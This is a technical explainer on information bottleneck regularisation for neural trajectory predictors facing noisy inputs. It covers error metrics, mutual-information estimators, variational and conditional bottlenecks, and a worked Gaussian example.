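# Information bottleneck regularisation against input noise in neural trajectory predictors

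## Trajectory predictors, noisy inputs and the information bottleneck

A trajectory predictor is a neural network that forecasts where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from their recent positions. Self-driving cars need these forecasts to plan. For example, whether it is safe to pull out at a junction depends on where the oncoming car will be in four seconds. The recent positions come from cameras, radar and laser scanners and are always slightly wrong, and a small error in them can cause a large error in the forecast.

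Information bottleneck regularisation penalises a network during training for how much information its internal representation retains about the input. The idea dates from 1999 and was originally unrelated to traffic. Some researchers have since applied it to trajectory predictors, partly in the hope that a network forced to discard some information will discard the measurement error.

### From observed tracks to predicted paths

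The task has a fairly standard definition. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026), the predictor receives a road graph (lanes, crosswalks and other fixed features) and the recent histories of the relevant road users. For each road user, it returns K possible future paths, usually 6, with a confidence score for each path. It returns several paths because the same past fits several futures. For example, a car slowing down before a junction may be about to turn or may be giving way.

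In the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the target agent is the road user whose future is being predicted, and the surrounding agents are the others that may influence it. An agent's state is its position at one moment, often with its speed and heading, and its observed track is a sequence of past states. In Argoverse 2, a collection of about 250,000 driving scenes from six US cities, tracks have ten states a second, and the network receives five seconds of the track and predicts the next six seconds. Pedestrian benchmarks sample positions less often, with 8 observed positions over 3.2 seconds and 12 future positions over 4.8 seconds.

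The network typically has three stages. First, an encoder turns each track and each piece of the map into a vector of numbers. Early encoders drew the scene as an image and ran an image-recognition network over it. Most current ones keep tracks and lanes as sequences of points and process them with graph networks or with attention, which computes weighted sums whose weights depend on the content. An interaction stage then mixes the vectors, so that the target agent's vector reflects the lane it is in and the car in front. Finally, a decoder turns the result into K paths. Some decoders start from preset endpoints or manoeuvres and adjust them, while others produce the coordinates directly.

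Noise enters at the encoder, through the tracks of both the target agent and the surrounding agents. The vectors between the encoder and decoder are the representation, T, where a bottleneck usually goes. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026), for example, places one right after the encoder for surrounding agents, so that it compresses the information from those agents but not from the target's own track.

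### minADE, minFDE and miss rate

Three error measures recur in nearly every experiment. Write y(t) for the true position at future step t, ŷₖ(t) for the k-th predicted path, and T_F for the last step. The minimum final displacement error is the distance from the true endpoint to the nearest predicted endpoint:

minFDE = minₖ ‖ŷₖ(T_F) − y(T_F)‖

The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the distance between the true path and the best predicted path, averaged over all future steps. Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, define the best path as the one whose endpoint is closest to the true endpoint. Other authors choose the path with the lowest average error, which gives slightly smaller numbers. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted endpoint lands close enough to the true one. Argoverse 2 uses a threshold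 of 2 metres. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset uses a rectangle aligned with the true heading, whose size depends on the agent's speed, so miss rates from the two datasets aren't comparable.

All of these measures use the true future to pick the best of K paths, which no car on the road can do. For DeMo++, a predictor that ranked eighth on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard at the time of their study, Salehi and colleagues report a minADE of 0.61 m over six paths but 1.50 m for the single path with the highest confidence, both on clean tracks. Knoche and colleagues point out that the measures also conflict, because bunching several paths around the most likely outcome lowers minFDE, while spreading them out lowers the miss rate. A training method that changes the spread of the paths can therefore improve one measure and worsen the other without changing how well the network models the traffic.

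### A pedestrian walking in a straight line

In the simplest case, a pedestrian walks at constant velocity, and a predictor sees 8 positions and must predict where the pedestrian will be 12 steps after the last one. There are two natural rules for this prediction.

One rule repeats the last step, from p₇ to p₈, twelve times, so the forecast is p₈ + 12(p₈ − p₇), or 13p₈ − 12p₇. The other rule fits a least-squares line through all eight positions and extends it. Both rules have zero error on clean tracks.

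Now add an independent random error to every observed coordinate, Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Under the two-point rule, the error in p₈ reaches the forecast multiplied by 13 and the error in p₇ multiplied by 12. Independent errors add in squares, so the forecast has a standard deviation of

0.2 · √(13² + 12²) ≈ 3.5 m

in each coordinate. At a walking pace of 1 m/s the pedestrian covers only 4.8 m in that time, so the forecast is close to useless.

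For the fitted line, the observation times are 1 to 8, with a mean of 4.5 and a sum of squared deviations of 42. The forecast is for time 20, which is 15.5 steps from the mean. The standard formula for the error of an extrapolated regression line then gives

0.2 · √(1/8 + 15.5²/42) ≈ 0.48 m,

about a seventh as much. The largest weight this rule puts on any single position is 1.4, where the two-point rule has 13. Nothing about the pedestrian or the sensor has changed between the two calculations.

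However, averaging causes errors when the pedestrian does something new. Suppose someone stands still for six observations, then sets off at 0.4 m per step and keeps going. Without noise, the two-point rule is again exactly right. The line fitted to all eight positions falls 4 m short because it includes the positions where the pedestrian was standing still.

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested the two-point rule against neural predictors on two standard pedestrian datasets. The rule had an average error of 0.39 m, against 0.44 m for the best network among those that output a single path, although Schöller and colleagues warn that it is "sensitive to measurement noise" because it does no filtering. Two networks resembled the rule in relying mainly on the latest observed step, which accounted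 for 68% of the total influence on the output in one and 80% in the other. In the slope of a least-squares line through eight points, the latest step has a weight of one twelfth, about 8%. Retraining the networks with only the latest step as input left the error about the same. These are small networks on pedestrian data, and shares of influence don't measure how much a network amplifies input noise. Still, this reliance on the latest step is to be expected, because averaging brings no benefit on clean tracks and so training does not favour it.

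### Clean error, noisy error and sensitivity

Three quantities are easily confused here. Clean error is the prediction error on unperturbed tracks, noisy error is the error on tracks with added noise, and sensitivity is how much the error changes between the two. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, a survey by Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), describes robustness as producing consistent outputs when the observed history changes slightly. This description covers sensitivity but not whether the outputs are accurate.

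The usual formula comes from Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*. For n test scenes,

Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ | minADE(perturbed scene i) − minADE(original scene i) |

They perturbed each scene by removing road users. Human labellers marked which agents could have influenced the driver of the recording car, and the researchers deleted all the others. This should hardly affect a good predictor, but the minADE of the predictors they tested changed by 0.07 to 0.23 m, or 25–38% of its original value. The most accurate model was not necessarily the least sensitive. The formula uses the absolute value because the perturbation improved the prediction in a large fraction of scenes, and a plain average would have let those scenes cancel the ones where it got worse. Jost and colleagues later applied the formula to Gaussian noise on the tracks.

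A model can score a perfect zero on Abs(Δ) by ignoring its input. To illustrate this, we add a third "predictor" to the pedestrian example, which always outputs the same fixed spot, 5 m from where the pedestrian ends up. The errors below are average straight-line distances at the final step, with 0.2 m of noise in each coordinate. They are about a quarter larger than the per-coordinate figures because they combine both directions.

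| Predictor | Clean error | Noisy error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two positions | 0 m | 4.4 m | 4.4 m |
| Line through all eight | 0 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Always the same spot | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |

The fixed spot does best on sensitivity, and the two rules tie on clean error. Only the noisy error identifies the better rule for a car that has to work with noisy tracks. The loophole matters for the bottleneck in particular, because penalising what a network retains about its input pushes it some way towards the rule in the bottom row.

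Researchers often report Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the clean minADE, which can make a predictor appear less sensitive only because its clean error is larger. A change of 0.10 m is 10% for a predictor with a clean error of 1 m but 5% for one with a clean error of 2 m. And because minADE measures only the best of the K = 6 paths, the other five can change greatly without affecting it. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compared the sets of predicted paths with each other, without reference to the true future.

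A study that reports only average errors still provides a lower bound on sensitivity. The mean absolute change in error, Abs(Δ), cannot be smaller than the average noisy error minus the average clean error.

### Clean training and noisy training

Experiments on noise come in two designs, and their numbers mean different things.

In one, the researchers train on clean tracks and add noise only for the test. This mimics developing a predictor on a benchmark with polished tracks and then putting it in a car. The makers of Argoverse 2, for example, smooth and correct its tracks offline, with the whole recording available. Salehi and colleagues tested five current predictors trained on those tracks, adding two kinds of noise to the inputs. Sensor noise had a standard deviation of one thousandth of the distance to the object, at most 0.14 m. For objects reported only by other vehicles over radio,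 they added position errors with a standard deviation of up to 2 m. With sensor noise alone, the minADE of DeMo++ over six paths rose from 0.61 to 0.86 m. With the largest position errors added as well, it reached 2.46 m, and the miss rate rose from 12% to 33%. By the lower bound above, Abs(Δ) was at least 1.85 m.

The other design, used in *NATRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), has noise in both training and test. *NATRA* treats the dataset's tracks as clean and adds noise only to the observed part, so the network learns to predict a clean future from a noisy past. Its main noise levels for pedestrians are 0.2 and 0.4, which it justifies as 20% and 40% of a walking speed of about 1 m/s. That comparison understates the noise. A pedestrian at that speed moves 0.4 m between two observations 0.4 seconds apart, and with 0.2 m of noise on each position the measured step is off by 0.28 m, or 70%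 of the distance moved.

The designs differ in the source of the error. With noisy training, the remaining error comes mostly from information that the noise has destroyed, plus the ordinary shortcomings of the network. With clean training there is also a mismatch, because the network was never trained on jagged tracks. The pedestrian example shows how much this mismatch can matter. A network trained on clean straight tracks may settle on either rule, since both have zero training error. On noisy tracks, the two-point rule produces much larger errors, so ordinary training on squared error favours something like the fitted line, even without an information penalty. Consistent with this, when Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ on noisy tracks, its errors stayed within about 1.2 times their clean values at every noise level used in training.

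A method that lowers error on noisy inputs after clean training may therefore have only corrected the mismatch between training and test data, which training on noise might have corrected more simply. Hagenus and colleagues keep the two designs apart for a related reason. Testing on perturbed data evaluates a model, while training on it changes the model and often reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data. In both designs the noise is nearly always synthetic and independent across time steps, whereas *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, 2026) concerns the gap between benchmark annotations and the output of real perception systems.

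### Mutual information

To penalise "how much the code retains about the input" one needs a number for it. Mutual information, written I(X;T), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables with finitely many values it is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) · log [ p(t|x) / p(t) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The ratio compares how probable a code t is once the input x is known with how probable it was beforehand. If T has nothing to do with X the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, natural logarithms in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

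The case to keep in mind is the Gaussian channel. Let X be a Gaussian quantity with variance S and let T be X plus independent Gaussian noise with variance N. Then

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits.

S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1, T carries half a bit of information about X; at 3 it carries one bit, and at 15 two bits. For example, if a coordinate varies between pedestrians with a standard deviation of 1 m and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the ratio is 25 and the measurement carries 2.35 bits about the true coordinate. Doubling the noise to 0.4 m removes a little under one bit, leaving 1.43.

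As N shrinks to zero, the formula goes to infinity, because a continuous number copied without error carries unlimited information in its endless decimal places. Neural networks compute exactly, so designers usually have to add noise to T to limit the information in a continuous code. This added noise is unrelated to the sensor's noise.

### The bottleneck objective

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines what makes information in a signal relevant. Its leading example is speech. A recording contains orders of magnitude more information than a transcript of the words, and a listener who only wants the words can discard the rest. Someone trying to identify the speaker would keep quite different parts of the same recording. The paper therefore introduces a second variable, Y, and defines information in the signal, X, as relevant to the extent that it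 helps to predict Y. The best code then keeps as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X.

For a trajectory predictor, X is the observed scene, Y the future path and T the representation. Training should minimise

−I(Y;T) + β I(X;T).

The left-hand term decreases as T carries more information about the future, and the right-hand term increases as T carries more information about the input. The weight β sets the strength of this second penalty, so a larger β means stronger compression. Jost and colleagues use this form. Tishby and colleagues attached β to the other term, minimising I(X;T) − β I(Y;T), so a larger β means less compression in their paper. Anyone comparing papers has to check which convention each one uses.

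The network computes T from X alone and has no separate access to the future. It follows that T cannot say more about Y than X does, or I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;Y), an inequality that *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) puts at the root of the trade-off. By the same reasoning I(Y;T) can never exceed I(X;T). From this one can read off what happens at the extremes. With β at zero, retaining information about the input costs nothing, and nothing forces the network to discard any of it. With β at 1 or above, every bit costs at least as much as it can possibly earn, and a constant code, the same for every input, is already optimal. That is the predictor in the bottom row of the table. The useful range lies in between. (These thresholds hold for the exact quantities, which nobody can compute for a large network; the trainable versions replace both terms with estimates and have thresholds of their own.)

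The information bottleneck should filter out noise because the error in a measured position comes from the sensor and carries no information about where the pedestrian is going. If the representation T encodes this error, I(X;T) rises but I(Y;T) doesn't. That increases the objective, so a network that minimises the objective should discard the error first.

In the pedestrian example, one can rewrite the eight noisy values of a coordinate, without losing anything, as the level and slope of the fitted line plus six numbers that describe how the points scatter around it. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, the six scatter numbers contain no information about the walk. A code that keeps only level and slope is much smaller and predicts the future just as well. The two-point rule does so badly because its forecast also depends on the scatter. Tishby and colleagues noted that where such a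 summary (a sufficient statistic) exists, one can compress a great deal and still keep almost all the relevant information, and they listed filtering among the problems their principle covers. The remaining 0.48 m of error comes from slight errors in the level and slope themselves, which discarding the scatter does not reduce.

Li and colleagues follow this reasoning. Their method produces a cleaned-up track, and its training objective raises the mutual information between that track and the true future while lowering the mutual information between it and the noisy original. They expect the cleaned-up track to keep the part of the observation that is informative about the true future. Jost and colleagues instead targeted misleading information from surrounding road users, and added noise to the tracks as one of their robustness tests.

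The difference between those two studies shows that the argument depends on the training data. The objective can distinguish sensor noise from useful information only if the training tracks contain such noise. When the tracks are clean, the penalty makes the code coarser in whatever way reduces accuracy on clean data the least. The coarser code may also filter out noise in later inputs, but only as a side effect.

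## Turning the information penalty into a training loss

Training with the objective −I(Y;T) + βI(X;T) requires calculating both terms and their gradients from a batch of scenes. Neither term can be computed exactly for a deep network, so every practical method uses computable substitutes. These substitutes differ so much that the same β can put very different pressure on two networks to compress.

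### Why the exact penalty is out of reach

The formula for I(X;T) contains two probabilities, p(t|x) and p(t). The encoder determines p(t|x), but p(t) is an average over every scene that could occur, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of traffic scenes. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer et al., 2016) names two cases with exact solutions, one where all variables are discrete and one where they are all jointly Gaussian, but a trajectory predictor fits neither.

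Another problem is that ordinary networks add no noise to T, so nothing limits the information it carries. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that, with continuous inputs and many common activation functions, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. This holds even if T has far fewer dimensions than the input, so the penalty is infinite for good and bad networks alike.

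Treating the n training scenes as the only ones that exist doesn't give a useful training loss. The information is then at most log n, and as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, a network that gives each scene its own code always reaches this maximum. For 250,000 scenes, about the size of Argoverse 2, the maximum is about 18 bits. A small change to the weights leaves the information at that value, so the gradient is zero. Estimation software will still return a finite, changing number for such a network, but Amjad and Geiger warn that this number reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the information.

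One remedy is to add noise to T. The other is to replace mutual information with a different measure of dependence.

### The variational bottleneck

Alemi and colleagues add noise to the code T. For each scene, their encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every coordinate j of the code, and they sample T from the Gaussian with those parameters. This gives p(t|x) a simple known formula, but p(t) remains unknown.

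To get around p(t), they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖r), which measures how much a distribution p differs from another distribution r. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. I(X;T) is the average over scenes of KL(p(t|x)‖p(t)). Now put a fixed distribution r(t), the prior, in place of p(t):

average of KL(p(t|x)‖r(t)) = I(X;T) + KL(p(t)‖r(t)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(X;T), and a network that makes this bound small also makes I(X;T) small.

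Alemi and colleagues choose a standard Gaussian as the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. The divergence is the average of log p(t|x) − log r(t) over draws of t. For one coordinate, the first logarithm averages −½log(2πσ²) − ½, and the second averages −½log(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²), because the average of t² is μ² + σ². Subtracting and adding up the coordinates gives the penalty for one scene, in nats:

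½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every σ is 1 whatever the scene, in which case the code contains no information about the scene. Moving a mean from 0 to μ adds μ²/2 to the penalty. The penalty also grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which corresponds to the infinite information of the deterministic network. Alemi and colleagues saw the noise shrink towards zero in training when they set β close to zero.

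The bound is looser when the prior matches the codes poorly. For example, a coordinate whose mean varies between scenes with variance 0.75, and which has added noise of variance 0.25, has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 and so carries one bit. The average penalty is also one bit (0.69 nats), because the codes as a whole have variance 1, like the prior. If the means and the noise both double in scale, the coordinate still carries one bit, but the penalty rises to 1.5 nats, or 2.2 bits. The network can avoid this excess penalty by rescaling its code. An excess is harder to avoid if the codes form separate clusters, say for cars turning left and cars turning right, because a single bell curve fits two clusters badly. Part of the penalty then pushes the clusters together even where this removes no noise.

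There remains the problem of training through a random draw. The solution, reparameterisation, is to write the draw as

t = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε,

where ε comes from a standard Gaussian. All the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient passes through μ and σ as it would in any other network. One draw per scene gives a noisy gradient that is correct on average.

### The prediction term and squared error

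The other half of the objective, I(Y;T), needs p(y|t), the true distribution of futures given a code, which is also unknown. The decoder's own distribution, q(y|t), takes its place. By the same argument as before,

I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|t),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty of the future itself, which training cannot change. Minimising −log q(y|t) therefore raises a lower bound on I(Y;T). Both substitutions err on the same side, and the complete loss, −log q(y|t) plus β times the penalty, is an upper bound on the original objective up to a constant.

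Suppose the decoder outputs one path ŷ and q is a Gaussian around it with a fixed standard deviation s in every coordinate. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance, so

−log q(y|t) = ‖y − ŷ‖² / (2s²) + constant.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is squared error. A Laplace distribution would give absolute error instead.

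Programmers often leave out the factor 1/(2s²), which changes the meaning of β. A loss of squared error plus 0.1 times the penalty corresponds to β = 0.2 if s is 0.5 m, and to β = 5 if s is 0.1 m. With the exact objective, any β of 1 or more makes a constant code optimal, but a weight of 5 in a published loss may be mild or severe depending on the scale of the error. Jost and colleagues, for example, searched for the best weight between 0.01 and 100. The bounds used in the training loss also affect how strong a given β is. When Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits, its error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the code carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

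### Predictors with several paths

Squared error on a single path is a poor loss for traffic. If a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, the path with the lowest expected squared error runs between the two, where the car will certainly not go. A predictor with K paths ŷₖ and confidences πₖ needs a q with several peaks, such as a mixture of K Gaussians:

−log q(y|t) = −log Σₖ πₖ exp(−‖y − ŷₖ‖² / (2s²)) + constant.

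The bound on I(Y;T) holds for any q, so the derivation survives. It also survives a common shortcut, which is to keep only the path k* closest to the true one. Dropping the other terms from the sum can only increase the loss, which becomes

‖y − ŷₖ*‖² / (2s²) − log πₖ*

and is still on the safe side. Some predictors train on the distance to the best path alone. This amounts to giving all K paths the same confidence, which adds a constant log K, or 1.8 nats for six paths. The bound still holds, but the confidences get no training.

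The information penalty doesn't change as long as all K paths come from the same draw of t. A designer could instead draw K codes and decode one path from each, but the noise in T would then have to produce the difference between turning left and turning right. A larger β would change the spread of the paths, and therefore the minADE, for reasons unrelated to filtering the input.

### Sampled mode and mean mode

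After training, the predictor can either draw the noisy code t at random, as in training (sampled mode), or set t = μ(x) (mean mode). Alemi and colleagues tested their digit classifier with a single draw and with the class probabilities averaged over 12 draws, and averaging helped at intermediate values of β.

Averaging is harder with paths because the first path may turn left in one draw and right in the next, and their average does neither. Pooling the paths from 12 draws gives 12K candidates, which lowers minADE just because there are more of them. Mean mode avoids both problems and always gives the same forecast for the same scene, but it also removes the noise that limited the information. T is again a deterministic function of X, so Amjad and Geiger's theorem applies and I(X;T) is infinite, however small the penalty was in training. Any benefit must then come from how training changed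 μ(x) and the decoder. When an experiment reports a penalty in bits and an error from mean mode, the penalty applies to the noisy code, not to the deterministic code that produced the error.

### Conditioning on the target's own track

So far the penalty has covered everything in the scene. In the conditional version, X₁ stands for the surrounding agents, X₂ for the target agent's own track and T₁ for the compressed code of the surrounding agents. Training minimises

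−I(Y;T₁|X₂) + β I(X₁;T₁|X₂),

where the bar means "given that one already knows X₂". The compression term splits into two parts:

I(X₁;T₁|X₂) = I(T₁;X₁,X₂) − I(T₁;X₂).

The first part is everything the code contains about the scene. The second is whatever could have been worked out from the target's track, and the network isn't penalised for it. For example, a car in dense traffic drives at much the same speed as the car ahead. Suppose the two speeds have a correlation of 0.9 and T₁ records the speed of the car ahead with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15. The ordinary penalty is 2 bits, but the conditional penalty is only 0.97 bits, the amount that T₁ adds to what the target's own speed already provides. For a car arriving from a side road, whose speed is unrelated to the target's, the conditional penalty is the full 2 bits.

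*Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning* (Lee, Hyun and colleagues, 2023) developed this objective for chemistry. In one task, X₁ is a dye molecule, X₂ a solvent, and Y the wavelength the dye absorbs in that solvent. The network first uses both molecules to compute a vector for each atom of the dye. A small subnetwork then assigns each atom a probability of being kept. The network randomly selects which atoms to keep according to these probabilities, and replaces the vectors of the others with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the dye's atom vectors. It uses a smooth approximation of the random selection so that gradients can pass through this step.

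The loss handles the two parts of the compression term separately. For I(T₁;X₁,X₂), Lee and colleagues use the same kind of upper bound as the variational bottleneck, but their prior is the code of a dye in which noise has replaced every atom. For a dye with m atoms, the penalty is

−½ log A + A/(2m) + B²/(2m).

A is close to the number of atoms replaced by noise, and B measures how far the kept atoms differ from the average atom. Keeping more atoms makes A smaller and −log A larger, which raises the penalty. The second part, I(T₁;X₂), has to stay high. In one version, a single linear layer must reconstruct the solvent from T₁. In the other, the network must use T₁ to identify the matching solvent among all those in the batch. If this step works badly, it underestimates the shared information, and the loss penalises information that should be exempt.

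The prediction term also splits into two parts, −I(Y;T₁,X₂) + I(Y;X₂). Lee and colleagues dropped the second part because minimising it made the predictions worse. In a trajectory predictor, minimising it would train the encoding of the target's track to carry less information about the target's future.

In their ablation, the full conditional penalty gave the lowest error on two dye datasets. Penalising I(T₁;X₁,X₂) without subtracting the shared part did worse than an ordinary bottleneck applied to the dye, and sometimes worse than no bottleneck. These results are for molecules, but omitting the subtraction with vehicles would penalise the network for relating other cars to the target. Jost and colleagues take their objective from this work and condition on the encoded target track, but do not specify which bound they train with.

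A more direct method is to use a small network to compute the mean and variance of a Gaussian prior r(t₁|x₂) from the target's track. The average of KL(p(t₁|x₁,x₂)‖r(t₁|x₂)) is then an upper bound on I(X₁;T₁|X₂), with no subtraction needed. If the prior network is poor, the bound is loose and the penalty becomes closer to the unconditional one.

### Other estimators

**The pairwise bound.** Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2017), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, also add Gaussian noise to the code, but they compare the codes in a batch with each other instead of with a fixed prior. In its basic form, the bound for n scenes is

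I(X;T) ≤ −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−KL(p(t|xᵢ)‖p(t|xⱼ))) ].

If all codes have the same noise variance σ², the divergence between two codes is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The estimate handles clustered codes well because, according to *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (2017), the underlying entropy bound becomes exact when the clusters are well separated. However, the computation grows with n² instead of n, where n is the batch size, and the basic formula can never exceed log n, or 7 bits for a batch of 128. Once all the codes in a batch are far apart, the estimate stays at this limit and its gradient vanishes, which happens when the code retains the most information. Kolchinsky and colleagues widen each Gaussian by an amount they refit at every step, which lets the estimate go higher, and they use a larger batch for the penalty than for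 the prediction term.

The contrastive bound in *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) averages log p(t|x) over matching pairs of scene and code, then subtracts its average over mismatched pairs. If the code carries little information about the scene, mismatched pairs are almost as probable as matching ones and the difference is small. When p(t|x) is known, as it is with a Gaussian encoder, this difference is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the scene. When a second network has to learn p(t|x), the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. *CLUB* shows that if the learned version is within ε of the true one, the estimate is either still an upper bound or off by less than ε.

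Even with a known encoder, CLUB can be a very loose bound. For a Gaussian coordinate with signal-to-noise ratio R, it equals R nats, while the true information is ½ log(1 + R). At R = 3, CLUB's gradient is eight times that of the true information, so the same β compresses informative coordinates much more than a penalty on the true information would.

**MINE.** The estimator in *MINE* (2018) bounds the information from below. It trains a separate network f to give high scores to matching pairs and low scores to mismatched ones, which come from shuffling the codes within the batch:

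I(X;T) ≥ average of f over matching pairs − log(average of exp(f) over mismatched pairs).

With enough data, this estimate is unlikely to be too high, as *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) notes. That helps when maximising information, but a penalty needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. If f gives every pair the same score, the estimate is zero whatever the code contains, so the encoder can lower its penalty by storing information in a form that f fails to detect. Cheng and colleagues consider lower bounds unsuitable for minimisation for this reason, and *MINE* notes that its gradients on small batches are biased. Some researchers still use the estimate as a penalty, for example in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), where robots learn manipulation from demonstrations.

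**Kernel measures.** The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and Cauchy–Schwarz mutual information don't bound I(X;T) in either direction. They are different measures of dependence, both zero when X and T are independent. Each starts from a kernel, a similarity score such as exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2w²)) with a chosen width w. HSIC tests whether scenes with similar inputs also have similar codes. If K and L are the tables of similarities between the n inputs and between the n codes, and C is the matrix that subtracts averages, the usual estimate is

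HSIC = trace(K C L C) / (n − 1)².

The Cauchy–Schwarz measure compares the joint density p(x,t) with the product p(x)p(t):

−log [ (∫ p(x,t) p(x) p(t))² / (∫ p(x,t)² · ∫ p(x)² p(t)²) ].

Yu and colleagues estimate the densities with kernels, so they need neither a prior nor a Gaussian encoder. Both measures stay finite for a deterministic network because the kernel blurs differences much smaller than its width w. But if w is fixed, the network can shrink its whole code until the kernel barely separates the scenes, and the decoder can scale the code back up. The penalty then falls almost to zero although the code has lost no information. Normalising the code, or setting w from the code's spread, prevents this.

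The table compares the estimators on a single Gaussian coordinate that carries exactly one bit. The values follow from the formulas, with unlimited data.

| Estimator | Type | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior, scale of code matches | upper bound | 1.0 bit |
| Fixed prior, code twice as large | upper bound | 2.2 bits |
| Pairwise, basic form | upper bound | 1.5 bits |
| CLUB, known encoder | upper bound | 4.3 bits |
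| MINE | lower bound | 1 bit at most |
| HSIC, Cauchy–Schwarz | neither | different scale |

A loose upper bound makes the network discard more information than β would require, which mainly reduces accuracy. A loose lower bound is worse for robustness because the penalty can be small even when the code still contains the noise.

### One training step

The following step trains a K-path predictor with the variational bottleneck. The encoder outputs log σ² instead of σ, which keeps the variance positive. Only the penalty line changes for the conditional version with a learned prior.

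```
take a batch of observed scenes x and true future paths y

for each scene:
    mu, logvar = encoder(x)
    eps        = random draw from a standard Gaussian
    t          = mu + exp(logvar / 2) * eps

    paths, conf = decoder(t)              # K paths, K confidences
    dist[k]     = squared distance from paths[k] to y, for each k
    best        = the k with the smallest dist[k]

    prediction = dist[best] / (2 * s^2) - log(conf[best])
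    penalty    = 0.5 * sum(mu^2 + exp(logvar) - 1 - logvar)

loss = batch average of (prediction + beta * penalty)
move the weights of encoder and decoder a small step down the gradient of loss

at test time:
    sampled mode: t = mu + exp(logvar / 2) * eps
    mean mode:    t = mu
```

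## Why compression can reduce the effect of noise, and when it cannot

When every quantity is Gaussian and the network is linear, we can calculate the effect of a bottleneck exactly, without training anything. No real trajectory predictor is that simple, but the calculation shows where a benefit can come from and how large it can be.

### One noisy coordinate

Take the coordinate used earlier to illustrate mutual information. Its true value S varies between pedestrians with a standard deviation of 1 m around an average of zero. The sensor adds noise of 0.2 m, and the predictor receives the sum, X. To keep the algebra short, let the quantity to be predicted be S itself, so Y = S. The squared correlation between X and Y is then

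ρ² = Var S / Var X = 1 / 1.04 ≈ 0.96.

Without a bottleneck, the best prediction is ρ²X. It is slightly closer to zero than the measurement, because noise probably accounts for part of the size of an unusually large measurement.

With a bottleneck, the decoder sees only T = X + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise of variance N. The channel formula gives I = ½ log₂(1 + Var X/N) bits, which rearranges to

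Var X / (Var X + N) = 1 − 2^(−2I).

The best prediction from T is again a fixed fraction of what the decoder sees. The fraction is the covariance of Y and T, which is Var S, divided by the variance of T:

a = Var S / (Var X + N) = ρ² (1 − 2^(−2I)).

This fraction, *a*, is the response of the prediction to its input. If an error shifts the measurement by 10 cm, the prediction moves by *a* × 10 cm on average. The response is 0.96 with unlimited bits, 0.83 with 1.45 bits and 0.48 with half a bit.

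In mean mode, the prediction is aX. Its average squared error is the sum of (1 − a)², from shrinking the true value, and a² times the variance of the sensor noise. Sampled mode adds a²N, from the noise in the code.

If the sensor at test time adds further independent noise of 0.4 m beyond that in training, the squared error rises by a² · 0.16 in both modes. The table gives squared errors in m².

| Code | Response | Training noise only | With extra noise |
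|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.186 |
| 1.45 bits, mean mode | 0.83 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| 1.45 bits, sampled mode | 0.83 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| 0.5 bits, mean mode | 0.48 | 0.279 | 0.316 |

Sensitivity to noise falls steadily as compression increases. The extra noise adds 0.148 to the squared error without a bottleneck, 0.111 with 1.45 bits and 0.037 with half a bit. The total error under the extra noise falls at first, then rises well above its value without a bottleneck.

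In this example, compression is shrinkage towards the average. The code can't separate the noise from the signal, because both arrive in the same number, so the decoder responds less to everything. Shrinkage helps only if its amount suits the noise at test time. The 1.45 bits in the table are ideal because the total noise variance at test time is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, which makes the best response 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, and 1.45 bits produce that response. With less than about 0.95 bits, the predictor does worse than with no bottleneck, even on the noisier sensor. If the sensor is no noisier at test time than in training, any compression increases the error.

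Even the ideal choice lowers the typical error on the noisier sensor only from 0.43 m to 0.41 m, and it raises the typical error on the original sensor from 0.20 m to 0.24 m. Training on measurements with the full noise would have produced the same response of 0.83 without any penalty.

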